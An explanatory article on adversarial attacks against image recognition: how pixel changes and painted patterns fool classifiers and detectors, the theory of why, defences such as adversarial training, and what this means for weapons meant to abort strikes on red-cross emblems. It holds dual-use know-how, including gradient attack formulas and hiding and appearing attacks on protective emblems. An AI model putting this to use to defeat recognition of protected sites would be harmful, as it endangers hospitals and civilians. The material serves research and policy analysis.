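# Adversarial attacks on image recognition and what they mean for weapons that must recognise the red cross or a hospital

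## Image recognition, attacks on it, and the proposal to use it in weapons

Adversarial attacks on image recognition are deliberate changes to a picture, or to an object in front of a camera, that make recognition software err where a person would not. Since 2013 researchers have built such attacks against software that labels photographs, reads traffic signs and finds people and vehicles. In *AI in Weapons* (2018), Scholz and Galliott proposed making weapons more humane by equipping them with software that recognises a red cross, a protected site or a sign of surrender and cancels the strike. An opponent who could fool that software with paint might remove this protection from a hospital or gain it for an arms depot.

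### From pixels to labels and boxes

A digital colour image is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, which give the strength of red, green and blue. An image 224 pixels square, a common input size, holds 150,528 numbers. A classifier is a model that assigns one label to a whole image. It passes the numbers through many layers of multiplication and addition, with a simple non-linear step after each layer, and ends with one score for every label on a fixed list. A training program sets the multipliers. It runs the model on many labelled images and, after each batch, shifts the multipliers slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

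A formula called softmax then turns the scores into confidences that add up to one. If z is the score for a label, its confidence is e^z divided by the sum of e^z over all the labels. Suppose a model has three labels and gives "red cross" a score of 4, "stop sign" 2 and "billboard" 1. The confidences are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the model returns "red cross". A confidence of 0.84 does not mean that the answer is right 84 times in a hundred, and a classifier can be wrong even at 0.99. This model also cannot return "none of these", because that label is not on its list.

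Object detection is a harder task, because a scene may hold several objects or none. An object detector draws a box round each object it finds in an image and labels it. Faster R-CNN, a widely used design from 2015, works in two stages. One part of the network proposes rectangles that are likely to hold an object, and another part labels the contents of each rectangle and adjusts its edges. The YOLO family of detectors ("you only look once") skips the proposals and computes boxes and labels for the whole image in a single pass.

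Either design first produces a long list of candidate boxes, each with a position, a label and a confidence score. Most are worthless, so the software discards every box whose score is below a reporting threshold that the developer sets, for instance 0.5. When several of the remaining boxes have the same label and overlap heavily, many detectors keep only the one with the highest score.

If a detector gives the cross on a hospital roof a confidence of 0.45 and the threshold is 0.5, it reports nothing. A developer can lower the threshold to 0.3 and catch that cross, but the detector will then produce more false reports from shop signs and roof markings. In a weapon that cancels strikes when it detects a cross, the lower threshold would spare more hospitals but also cancel more lawful attacks. Distance also makes crosses easier to miss. If a camera spreads a scene 350 metres wide over 1,000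 pixels, a two-metre cross is only about six pixels across, which leaves little detail to recognise even when nobody has tampered with it.

### What counts as an attack

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes adversarial examples as altered inputs that stay similar to the original but change the model's prediction to one the attacker wants. In the usual mathematical formulation, the attacker starts with an image x whose correct label is y and looks for a change d that makes the model mislabel x + d, without moving any pixel value by more than a small limit, often 8 steps on a scale of 255. Other attacks limit the area of the change instead of its strength. An adversarial patch, a printed pattern placed on or near an object, can change the pixels it covers by any amount.

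The comparison with a human observer is what separates an adversarial example from other ways of defeating recognition. A tarpaulin over a red cross hides it from people as well as from software. A large, plain red cross on an ammunition store deceives people too, and armies could practise that deception long before anyone trained a neural network. Fog and dust cause errors that nobody designed. (Usage varies: Kwik, a legal scholar, applies the word "adversarials" to countermeasures against military AI in general.)

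Attacks differ first in how much the attacker knows about the target model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it and can calculate, for every pixel, whether a slightly higher value would raise or lower the score of the correct label. The attacker then changes every pixel in the direction that lowers the score, and repeats the process until the label changes. As NIST points out, this assumes a very strong attacker, and researchers study the case mainly to find out how a system performs in the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the model is built but may be able to submit images and read the answers. NIST places a range of gray-box attacks between the two, such as one by an attacker who knows the model's architecture but not its trained values.

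An army that wanted to fool a missile's seeker would seldom have the seeker's model or be able to send it test images, unless it had captured a seeker. It would have to use a transfer attack, in which the attacker trains or downloads a substitute model, computes the pattern on that, and relies on the target model to make the same mistake. Whether it does has to be tested, and a high success rate against a model the attacker has full access to is weak evidence that the attack would work on one the attacker can't access.

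The effect of an attack on a detector depends on the attacker's aim. A hiding attack stops the detector from reporting an object that is there, and only has to push the detector's confidence below the reporting threshold. An appearing attack makes the detector report an object that is not there, which takes only one candidate box pushed above the threshold. In a mislabelling attack, the detector still draws a box around the object but gives it the wrong label, such as "speed-limit sign" for a stop sign. Some of these attacks could defeat a weapon's abort function, meaning software that cancels an ordered strike when it recognises a protected object. If a red cross is hidden or mislabelled, the software receives no protected label and the strike goes ahead. If an appearing attack makes the detector report a red cross that is not there, the software cancels the strike.

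Digital attacks edit the pixel values after the camera has captured the image, while physical attacks alter the object itself with paint, stickers, cloth or a printed sheet. A precisely computed pattern may stop working once it is printed and photographed, because of the limits of the printer's inks, changes in light, viewing angle and distance, motion blur, and the camera's own processing. Someone on the ground would have to break into the electronics of a weapon in flight to edit its pixels, so the results on physical attacks are the relevant ones for hospitals and depots.

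They are also harder to compare, because experimenters measure success in different units. An attack that works in 80 per cent of video frames still leaves one frame in five in which the detector reports the object. A weapon that aborts after a single report would very probably still abort, but one that requires reports in most frames would not.

### The emblem and the hospital behind it

The protective emblem is the red cross, red crescent or red crystal displayed to show protection under the law of armed conflict. Its purpose from the beginning was to let combatants recognise from a distance what they must not shoot at. According to *A next generation protective emblem*, states first accepted the red cross as an international emblem in the Geneva Convention of 1864, to protect wounded soldiers. Today a medical unit can show an emblem on flags or patches, some of them visible to infrared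 devices, and can add light signals, radio signals or electronic markings such as radar beacons.

Under the Geneva Conventions and their first Additional Protocol, a hospital is protected because of what it is and does, whether or not it displays a cross. The emblem makes that protection visible. Some hospitals have no emblem, or have one that nobody can make out from the air, and medical staff also work in tents and in buildings put up for other purposes. Recognising the emblem and recognising a hospital are therefore separate tasks for software. The emblem is a simple shape in standard colours, but hospitals have no common appearance, and software that had learned only the emblem would miss every unmarked one.

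People can fail to recognise both hospitals and the emblems that mark them. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) discusses the US attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan in 2015 and attacks by the Saudi-led coalition on hospitals in Yemen. According to the paper, the hospitals had reported their positions, were on no-strike lists and displayed a red crescent, but the attackers still mistook them for military targets. The Afghan attack and most of the Yemeni ones arose from dynamic targeting, in which forces pick and strike a target at short notice and have little time to consult lists. The paper adds that a pilot aiming with an infrared sensor may not be able to tell a coloured marking from its background. Software using the same sensor would have the same problem, even if no one tried to deceive it.

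### A weapon that can only refuse

Scholz was then chief scientist of an Australian defence research centre for autonomous systems, and Galliott led a group on values in defence technology at the University of New South Wales. They were responding to the campaign to ban autonomous weapons, which had sent Australia's prime minister an open letter in November 2017. Scholz and Galliott argue that a complete ban on AI in weapons could block remedies for harm that ordinary weapons already do. Their examples include a guided bomb that hits a railway bridge as an unexpected passenger train crosses it and a missile that hits a Red Cross facility. They see no reason why a weapon with an advanced seeker could not "identify a symbol of the Red Cross and abort an ordered strike".

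Scholz and Galliott call their design minimally-just AI, or MinAI. A human orders the strike, and the target data come from outside the weapon. On the way, software in the weapon examines the target area for protected symbols, protected locations, basic signs of surrender such as radio beacons, and possibly people who are out of the fight because they are wounded or captured. If it recognises one that is unexpected given the mission data, a failsafe overrides the order. The software cannot choose a target or begin an attack. Scholz and Galliott describe it as an "elementary suppressor" of lethal action that humans have initiated, with rules that engineers can fix in code. They concede that the recognition tasks range from easy to difficult. The check on locations needs no image recognition, since developers could load the coordinates of known hospitals into the weapon, so adversarial paint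 would not affect it.

MinAI responds only to "unexpected" emblems, meaning those that nobody noticed before the order to attack or that came into view after it. Suppose planners have noticed a red cross on a warehouse, asked the Red Cross about it and concluded that the enemy put it there as a trick. The emblem is then expected, and the weapon ignores it. This prevents a known false emblem from working as a shield, but it also means that the software doesn't help when planners know of a real hospital and wrongly decide that it is a lawful target.

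Scholz and Galliott contrast MinAI with the "ethical governor" designed by the roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues, which they regard as the most advanced prototype of what they call maximally-just AI. In Arkin's design, a reasoning engine in the robot proposes lethal actions, and the governor tests each proposal against a formal encoding of the laws of war and the rules of engagement. It must determine whether an attack is permissible at all, which includes assessing proportionality by weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage. MinAI deals only with a few things that are always impermissible. Scholz and Galliott accept that the more ambitious system could do some good that theirs cannot, such as ensuring that an ethically obligatory attack takes place. But it would rely on complex and possibly faulty machine logic, with more potential to introduce fatal errors itself,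 and they conclude that morality does not require anyone to build it.

If a governor errs, it may approve an unlawful attack that the robot itself proposed. If an abort function misses an emblem, it leaves in place a strike that a person has already ordered, and if it reports an emblem that is not there, it cancels a strike that might have been lawful. Because a person orders the strike, an abort function falls outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* (2019), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defines such a weapon as one with autonomy in the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. A weapon could have both a governor and an abort function.

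### What the proposal claims about being fooled

Scholz and Galliott expected the objection that an enemy would tamper with the software. They call fielding countermeasures against MinAI anti-humanitarian and possibly illegal, but grant that many fighters ignore the law. They argue that if a target's defenders damage the seeker to save themselves, this shows that the target is not a humanitarian object, so the weapon does not need its abort function. Disabling the function to cause a humanitarian disaster, they say, is a crime and can succeed only if the attacking side has already misjudged the target.

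An enemy can also simply put a real red cross on a military object. The paper classes this as perfidy, which in law means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by falsely inviting trust in legal protection. It proposes checking suspicious sites with the Red Cross, watching wide areas for new emblems, and having the weapon respond only to unexpected emblems.

The proposal discusses adversarial examples separately and describes two possible attacks. In an appearing attack, someone could paint a red cross that a weapon's seeker recognises but people cannot see. In a hiding attack, someone could paint marks that look like weathering over a real emblem, so that the software no longer recognises it and people notice nothing wrong. The invisible cross is a problem for the proposal's own safeguard, because planners cannot list an emblem as expected if they cannot see it, and the weapon would treat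 it as a reason to abort.

Scholz and Galliott base their answer to both possibilities on research with stop signs. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues had put stickers on a stop sign and caused a classifier to label it a speed-limit sign. Lu and colleagues then reported in October 2017 that standard detectors still recognised such signs. Scholz and Galliott agree with Lu and colleagues. They write that the earlier team had confused detectors with classifiers and had cropped the sign out of each picture by hand, which left out the work that a detector does. They find it "difficult to conceive of a universal defeat for a detector" under varying angles, ranges and light, but add that the matter needs more research. Neither experiment involved a protective emblem. Scholz and Galliott link the results to the emblem by remarking that a stop sign is "of course similar to a Red Cross symbol".

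They also want governments to make MinAI code and data, including pictures of red crosses in real settings, open to everyone, so that researchers can keep attacking and hardening the software and poorer states can afford it. With that access, an opponent would have at least an excellent substitute model for transfer attacks. They say that international rules against tampering would strengthen their case, but that the moral imperative "remains undiminished" even without them.

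Months later, Galliott and Scholz (2018) made these claims again in nearly the same words in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, an article in the winter issue of a US Air Force journal. They cited a newer version of the sticker experiment, from a conference in June 2018, but still relied on Lu and colleagues' paper of October 2017 as evidence that detectors resist such attacks. They repeated the call for more research and reached the same conclusion.

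Galliott and Scholz developed the idea further in two books. *The Case for Ethical AI in the Military* (2020) adds a code of fourteen guidelines for MinAI, including one on the security of the weapons, and discusses the danger of complacency, which their 2018 reply on countermeasures had left out. Their chapter in the 2021 volume *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* is also about MinAI, and replaces the "moral imperative" of the earlier titles with a "humanitarian imperative".

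The change of emphasis is clearer in the paper Scholz wrote with Devitt and colleagues. They state that deliberate "spoofing" may make AI that identifies protected objects less useful, as may the difficulty of keeping algorithms up to date in a changing environment. Instead of relying on the strength of detectors, they propose a network in which hospitals, aid organisations and armed forces exchange authenticated messages about protected sites, and in which people and software check each other for mistakes. *A next generation protective emblem* takes a similar approach, proposing an emblem that works across several frequencies and a signal that the receiver can authenticate. Under either scheme, a hospital's protection would no longer depend on a painted sign alone.

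## Mathematical results on why these errors exist and whether they can be removed

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that deep networks are easy to fool because they are too linear, meaning that they behave too much like a simple weighted sum. Researchers had first blamed adversarial examples on overfitting, or on deep networks being extremely non-linear.

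### Many tiny changes that add up

Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding the products. An attacker who can change each value by up to a small amount ε raises the score most by increasing every value with a positive weight and decreasing every value with a negative one. If there are n values and the weights have an average magnitude of m, the score rises by ε × m × n.

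An image 224 pixels square has 150,528 values, here on a scale from 0 to 1. If every weight has size 0.001 and the attacker changes every value by 4/255, which people would hardly notice, the score shifts by 150,528 × 4/255 × 0.001, or about 2.4. If the attacker chose the direction of each change at random, most of the contributions would cancel. The typical shift would be about 0.006, because it would grow with the square root of the number of values (about 388) instead of with the number itself.

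In the earlier example with three labels, the model gave "red cross" a score of 4 and "stop sign" a score of 2. Lowering the "red cross" score by 2.4 leaves 1.6, so the model returns "stop sign". A shift of 0.006 doesn't change the label. A model can therefore cope well with ordinary camera noise and still fail under attack.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, for which the calculation is exact. Changing each pixel by a quarter of its range raised the model's error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent. They also trained a deeper network on digits with random noise added, and it misread 86 to 90 per cent of attacked digits, compared with 89 per cent without the noise.

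Several later papers disputed the linear explanation because deep networks are not weighted sums. Many networks are built from linear pieces, and if the explanation were exactly right, an image and its attacked version would lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they do not, and that a network is less linear in the direction of an attack than in a random direction. According to the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), Tanay and Griffin found classes of images on which even linear classifiers have no adversarial examples. After the controlled experiments in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020), Li, Fan and colleagues kept linearity as one of several causes, alongside the geometry of the categories and the rule that confidences must add up to one.

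These objections rule out exact linearity, but the adding-up argument needs only that the slope of the score stays roughly the same over the short distance an attacker moves. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved that this holds for convolutional networks, a type widely used for images, when the weights are random and there are two labels. The sign of the output decides the label. With high probability, the output is within some number a of zero, its slope is at least C, and the slope changes by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. An attacker who follows the slope for that distance therefore moves the output by at least 2a/C × 2C/3 = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the label flips.

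Daniely and Mehalel also show that a single step is enough with at least 95 per cent probability. The change is tiny. For an image of 150,528 values, its length as a vector is about 1/388 of the image's, times a constant that depends on the network. The proof requires smooth non-linear functions, which excludes a very common kind, and a fixed number of layers whose width does not increase too much from one to the next. It covers only untrained networks, so it shows that the weakness can arise without any flaw in the training data, but not whether training could remove it.

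### Patterns that people do not perceive

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute these errors to the data. Training rewards a model for using any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not a person could see it. They call a pattern "non-robust" if it predicts the label well but an attacker can easily reverse it.

Each image x has a label y, which is either +1 or −1. A feature f is any formula that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. The feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero, meaning that f tends to be higher for images labelled +1 than for those labelled −1. It is robust if that average stays above zero even after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every image. A non-robust feature is useful but not robust.

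To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs 32 pixels square in ten classes. For example, they took a photograph of a dog, computed a tiny change that made a standard model classify it as a cat, and labelled the result "cat". To a person, the new collection looks wrongly labelled. The researchers then trained a new model on it and tested that model on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It got 63.3 per cent right, compared with 95.3 per cent for a model trained on the original collection and 10 per cent for guessing.

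A stricter version of the experiment gave every class one fixed false label, so all dogs were labelled as cats. A model that learned from the visible animals would do worse than guessing on the real test images, but the newly trained model scored 43.7 per cent. The tiny changes to the images must have carried information that also helps identify real cats.

This also explains why an attack computed on one model often works on another, since models trained on similar data pick up similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures. Attacks on the original model most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these pictures. If governments published the training pictures for an abort function, as Scholz and Galliott propose, an opponent could train a substitute model on them, and it would probably learn many of the same non-robust features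 as the weapon's model.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes robust features as things like clear edges and meaningful combinations of colours, which the red cross has, and non-robust features as noise. The two are not always easy to separate, because *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) identifies small patterns that look meaningless alone but are entangled with meaningful ones. A model could learn to rely on the cross's bars and white ground, but ordinary training does not force it to.

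Ilyas and colleagues accepted that adversarial examples could have other causes too, and Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found a way to tell the causes apart. They trained four more copies of the attacked model from different random starts. An attack that also changed the copies' answers was using features of the data, while one that hardly changed them was exploiting a blind spot in the attacked model, which they call a bug. Weak attacks often exploited bugs, while most stronger ones used features.

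They then randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured attacked images, as they had with the training pictures. Images from an ordinary attack kept the attacker's label about 95 per cent of the time. Images built to work on only one model went back to their original label about 86 per cent of the time. Bugs would therefore be of little use to someone painting a sign, because they tend to vanish when the view changes and a new copy of the software would not share them. Attacks on features are more likely to survive both changes.

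Removing non-robust features from the training pictures has not proved a reliable way to make models resistant to attack. Ilyas and colleagues filtered a collection of pictures to keep mainly the features used by a robust model, and found that ordinary training on it produced some resistance. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, their model classified only 2.0 per cent of images correctly under attacks that changed each pixel value by up to 8/255. A model trained on attacked images, a method called adversarial training, classified 61.6 per cent correctly. Crawford and colleagues found that the filtered pictures still contained non-robust features.

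### When adversarial examples are inevitable

Both accounts leave open whether a better classifier could avoid the problem. In *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) proved a theorem that covers every possible classifier, provided the images meet certain conditions. They treat an image with n values as a point in an n-dimensional cube. They assume that the density of a class's images in the cube never exceeds some number U. The classifier labels every point in the cube and assigns no more than half of the cube to that class.

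Measure the size of a change by its length: square the change to each value, add up the squares and take the root. Then a random image of the class is either misclassified already or within a distance ε of an image with another label, with a probability of at least

1 − U × e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

(The published theorem has 2π in the exponent, a slip that Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) corrected in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*.)

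The proof relies on the fact that, in a cube with many dimensions, almost every point lies very close to any region that fills at least half the cube. This is not true in two or three dimensions. The space outside the class's region is at least that large, so only a tiny part of the cube is inside the class's region and far from its border. The limit U prevents the class's images from being concentrated in that part.

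U is lowest, at 1, when images are spread evenly through the cube, like television static. A distance of 2 is then enough for all but about three images in ten million. For our image of 150,528 values, whose cube has a diagonal of 388, that means changing each value by about 1.3 steps on the scale of 255.

Real photographs are unlike static because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. Photographs are therefore concentrated in small parts of the cube, which makes U very large, and the formula can then give a probability below zero, which guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues discuss this limitation and suggest that the variety within a class matters more than the number of pixels. They found photographs from CIFAR-10 far easier to attack than enlarged handwritten digits with about as many values. A red cross is a simple shape like a digit, but pictures of one on real buildings, in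 changing light and from many angles, are much more varied.

The guarantee also depends on how the attacker's changes are limited. If the limit applies to each pixel value separately, as in most experiments, the theorem guarantees almost nothing for large images. A companion theorem lets the attacker change only k values, but by any amount, and gives a probability of at least 1 − 2U × e^(−k²/n). With U = 1 again, changing 1,500 of the 150,528 values would be enough for all but one image in a million. This result is the closest to an adversarial patch, although the changed values may be scattered anywhere and may differ between images.

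The theorem does not apply to a classifier that can answer "don't know", since it need not divide the whole cube among its labels. Shafahi and colleagues note that an attacker could then push images into "don't know". For an abort function, that would be as bad as a wrong label. They conclude that the question in their title is ill-posed, because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how one measures a change.

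### Whether real images meet the conditions

In *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues estimated how much of the problem this kind of geometry can explain. Every imperfect classifier gets some images wrong, and an attacker succeeds by moving an image into the region where those errors lie. They searched for an error region of realistic size with as few other images near it as possible. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 to each pixel value, they found one that would expose only 29.21 per cent of images to error or attack. The adversarially trained network they used for comparison failed on 52.96 per cent. On handwritten digits the gap was small, 8.28 against 10.70 per cent. Geometry therefore could not explain all the failures on photographs, though training may not be able to produce a classifier with such an error region.

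*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) starts from the observation that people recognise objects despite tiny changes to pixels, so a fairly robust classifier must exist for ordinary images. The paper proves that a useful robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its images in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. Small regions alone are not enough, because two classes might share the same one. But if the regions are also far enough apart, a classifier can be robust by giving each region's label to every image an attacker could reach from it. The proof doesn't provide a general method for finding these regions, which is the hard part of building the software.

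Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues checked whether real classes are this compact by fitting a box round the images of each class and measuring its volume at several resolutions. For pictures of vegetable seeds 96 pixels square, the density limit U would have to be at least about e^80,000, while the factor e^(−πε²) for a fairly strong attack is about e^(−9). With numbers this far apart, the theorem guarantees nothing for these images. The volumes are rough, because the team had to add flipped, cropped and filtered copies of its pictures, but no plausible error is large enough to change this result.

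The team found that networks were easier to fool at higher resolutions. It trained 192 networks on three collections of pictures, using four network designs, four kinds of training or defence and four resolutions. As resolution rose from 64 to 400 pixels square, the mean squared change needed to fool the most robust network on 90 per cent of images fell about sixfold for photographs of food, and more than twentyfold for a task of identifying which AI generator had made a picture. In the food pictures, the typical change per pixel value fell from about 4.5 to about 1.9 steps on the scale of 255.

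The theorem's conditions are not met, yet attacks still become easier with more pixels, as the theorem would predict. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry, the data or the networks cause this. If the trend also holds for weapons, a seeker with a higher-resolution camera would show a small cross more clearly but would also be easier to fool with faint changes to the image's pixels.

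### How much of image space a network assigns to a class

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (March 2026), Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli proposed that these errors occur because the region a network assigns to each class is so large. They studied the set of all images that a network labels "cat", for example, with more than 90 per cent confidence. To sample this set, they started from random noise and repeatedly shifted the pixel values in the direction that raised the network's confidence in "cat", stopping when it passed 90 per cent. With a standard network, the resulting images still look like noise to a person.

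They then measured in how many directions these samples vary. If the variation along each independent direction is λ₁, λ₂ and so on, their main measure is (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² divided by (λ₁² + λ₂² + …), which equals k when the variation is equal in k directions and zero in all others. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the samples from a standard network had a dimension of about 3,060. Real photographs of a single class scored about 10 on the same measure. The paper compares the 3,060 with a figure of about 20 for photographs, but that figure comes from a second measure, based on distances between neighbouring samples. The network's region scored at least 500 on this second measure. For larger images, with 150,528 values each, the dimension was over 130,000 for a standard network and about 20 for photographs.

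If the "cat" region extends in almost every direction, any photograph of a dog is likely to be close to it. To test this, Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 networks, from one with no resistance to attack to some of the most robust available. The more robust networks had regions of lower dimension, and random images lay further from those regions. Even the best network's regions had about 250 dimensions, compared with 10 for photographs. In a few of the networks' lowest-dimensional classes, the search that began from noise ended in a recognisable deer, dog or horse.

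This is a correlation, and part of it may come from the method. Each search starts from noise and stops as soon as the confidence is high enough. If small changes to the noise are enough, the samples will be almost as varied as the noise itself, so an easily fooled network will tend to get a high dimension. Adversarial training might also cause both the robustness and the lower dimension. The paper's causal argument is a calculation for an idealised region, an ellipsoid placed at random in the cube. The average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid goes from few dimensions to all 3,072. A direct test would be to train networks for lower dimension and see whether they became harder to fool, but none of the 18 had been trained that way.

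The comparison also shows that the limits measured in 2019 were not final. One network from 2023 classified 71.07 per cent of images correctly under attacks of up to 8/255. It therefore failed on about 29 per cent, roughly the rate that Mahloujifar and colleagues had estimated to be possible.

### From tiny pixel changes to a printed sign

Most of these results concern faint changes spread over a whole image, whereas a printed sign changes one area strongly. So even with a proof that no change below 8/255 can fool a classifier, paint might still stop it from recognising a hospital. Mahloujifar and colleagues acknowledge that limits of this kind cover only some possible attackers.

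As a rough estimate from the linear example, a sign that covers 5 per cent of the image and changes each value there by half the full range would shift the score by about 3.8, more than the faint change to the whole image did. A distant cross six pixels across covers at most 36 pixels, or 108 values, and even the largest possible change to all of them would shift the score by only 0.1. A real detector gives more weight to the pixels in and around each candidate box, so a small sign could matter more than this suggests, but the theorems here are about classifiers and do not show how much more.

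The theorems also allow the attacker a different change for every image, whereas someone who paints a roof has to choose a single pattern that works at every height, angle and hour of the day. In the linear example, the pattern works only while its light and dark parts line up with the weights. If a change of view leaves three quarters of them correctly aligned, the shift of 2.4 drops to 1.2, and if only half are aligned it falls to almost zero. The attacks that survived in Crawford and colleagues' test had to withstand only flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes made on a computer, which alter an image far less than a missile's approach alters its view of a roof.

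## Experiments on digital images and the current state of defences

In 2013 Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found that changing a photograph too slightly for people to notice could make a neural network label it differently. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) were still measuring that difference between models and people in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. In most experiments between those years, researchers altered the pixel values of a stored photograph and passed the file straight to the model, with no printer, weather or camera involved.

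### Computing an attack from the slopes

Training uses a number called the loss, which is high when the model is wrong. For a classifier it is usually minus the natural logarithm of the confidence in the correct label, so a confidence of 0.84 gives a loss of 0.17 and a confidence of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.0. Training adjusts the model's multipliers to lower the loss. An attacker calculates how the loss changes with each pixel value, then adjusts the pixels to raise it.

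Goodfellow and colleagues did this in a single step:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇L(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, and ∇L the gradient, a list of slopes with one entry for each pixel value. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every value moves up or down by the full limit ε. If the model is a weighted sum, no other change within the limit does more damage. In a deep network, the slopes change as the image changes, so one large step can miss a more damaging change.

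The repeated version, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes smaller steps and recalculates the slopes after each one. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, give a formula equivalent to this:

dₜ = proj(dₜ₋₁ + α × sign(∇L(x + dₜ₋₁, y)))

The attack starts from a random change d₀ within the limit and moves each pixel value by α at every step. The projection, proj, then brings any value that has passed the limit back to it. With a limit of 8 and a step of 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, a value that was 100 in the original can end anywhere from 92 to 108. If a step takes it to 110, the program resets it to 108.

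The extra steps make attacks clearly more effective against models with some resistance. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that a defended network classified 60.4 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly under the one-step attack, 52.7 per cent after 20 steps and 51.1 per cent after 100.

### Why an attack on one model often works on another

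A transfer attack works better the more closely the gradients of the substitute model align with those of the target model. They tend to align because both models learn the shared patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found.

In the weighted sum from the previous section, changing every pixel value by 4/255 shifted the attacked model's score by 2.4. Suppose the target has weights of the same size, but only 60 per cent have the same sign as the substitute's. Then 60 per cent of the changes move the target's score in the intended direction and 40 per cent move it back, which leaves a fifth of the effect, or about 0.5. That is roughly eighty times the effect of random noise, but too little to close the gap of 2 between "red cross" and "stop sign". A change of 16/255 would shift the score by about 1.9, which is almost enough. Transfer attacks therefore usually need larger changes than white-box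 attacks. An attacker can also compute one change against several substitutes together, which favours slopes that many models share.

The strongest white-box attack does not always transfer best to other models. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs with 1,000 labels, and found that attacks that took many small steps transferred somewhat less well than one-step attacks. This is probably because the small steps follow details of the substitute model that the target doesn't have. The networks they tested are now ten years old, but the finding is a reason not to judge the threat to a secret model by how easily an attacker can fool a public one.

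### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training, the main defence, sets the model's multipliers θ by solving two problems, one inside the other:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over d of L(x + d, y) ]

In the inner problem, the attacker finds the change d within the limit that raises the loss most for each training image. In the outer problem, the developer chooses the multipliers that make this worst loss as low as possible on average. In practice, the program runs a few steps of PGD on each batch of images, keeps the correct labels, and adjusts the multipliers to classify the attacked versions correctly. It has to compute new attacks for every batch because a change that caused an error with earlier multipliers may not cause one after they are adjusted.

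Adversarial training takes a lot of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much as an ordinary one. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reduce the computation by training mostly on small images with a one-step attack, then briefly on full-size images with a three-step attack.

PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so the model learns to resist the attacks used in training but perhaps not others. Kurakin and colleagues found that models trained on one-step attacks resisted them, and that some classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones. This happened because the attack used the correct label to calculate its change to the image, and the models had learned to infer the label from that change. According to *Does simple trump complex?* (2025), a model trained against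 PGD may likewise fail against attacks not used in its training.

The problem also arises with changes that people can see. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on photographs overlaid with semi-transparent geometric shapes. This made the classifiers robust to new arrangements of the shapes but not to new colours. A developer who hardened an abort function against known patterns would have to expect an opponent to use different colours.

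### Why many defences failed

A defence can do well in a test by disrupting the attacker's calculation while leaving the model just as easy to fool. If a model rounds its internal values, for example, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the output, so the slopes are zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Slightly altered images that fool the model still exist. An attacker who knows about the rounding can look for them by replacing it with a smooth approximation when calculating the slopes, then trying the results on the real model. The attacker can also create images that fool a similar model without the defence, then use them against the defended one.

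Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues run *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defended models. Its rules are meant to exclude defences that make the attacker's calculation harder but do little for the model's robustness. In general, a model must have non-zero slopes, return the same answer every time for the same image, and run no optimisation while classifying. Defences that break these rules often have this weakness, unless they come with a provable guarantee.

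The ranking tests models with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes as the standard tool. Two are forms of PGD that adjust their step size automatically and use different loss functions. The third looks for the smallest change to an image that changes the label the model gives it. The fourth, Square Attack, tries out changes and observes the model's output, without using gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if the model labels it correctly under all four attacks.

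Croce and colleagues illustrated the count with 50 images, using only the two PGD attacks. A defended model labelled 46 of the clean images correctly. The first attack fooled it on 19 of those 46, and the second on one of the remaining 27, which left 26 of 50 correct, or 52 per cent. Ordinary PGD had left 58 per cent correct. The network that scored 51.1 per cent after 100 steps of PGD scored 48.1 per cent against the full AutoAttack.

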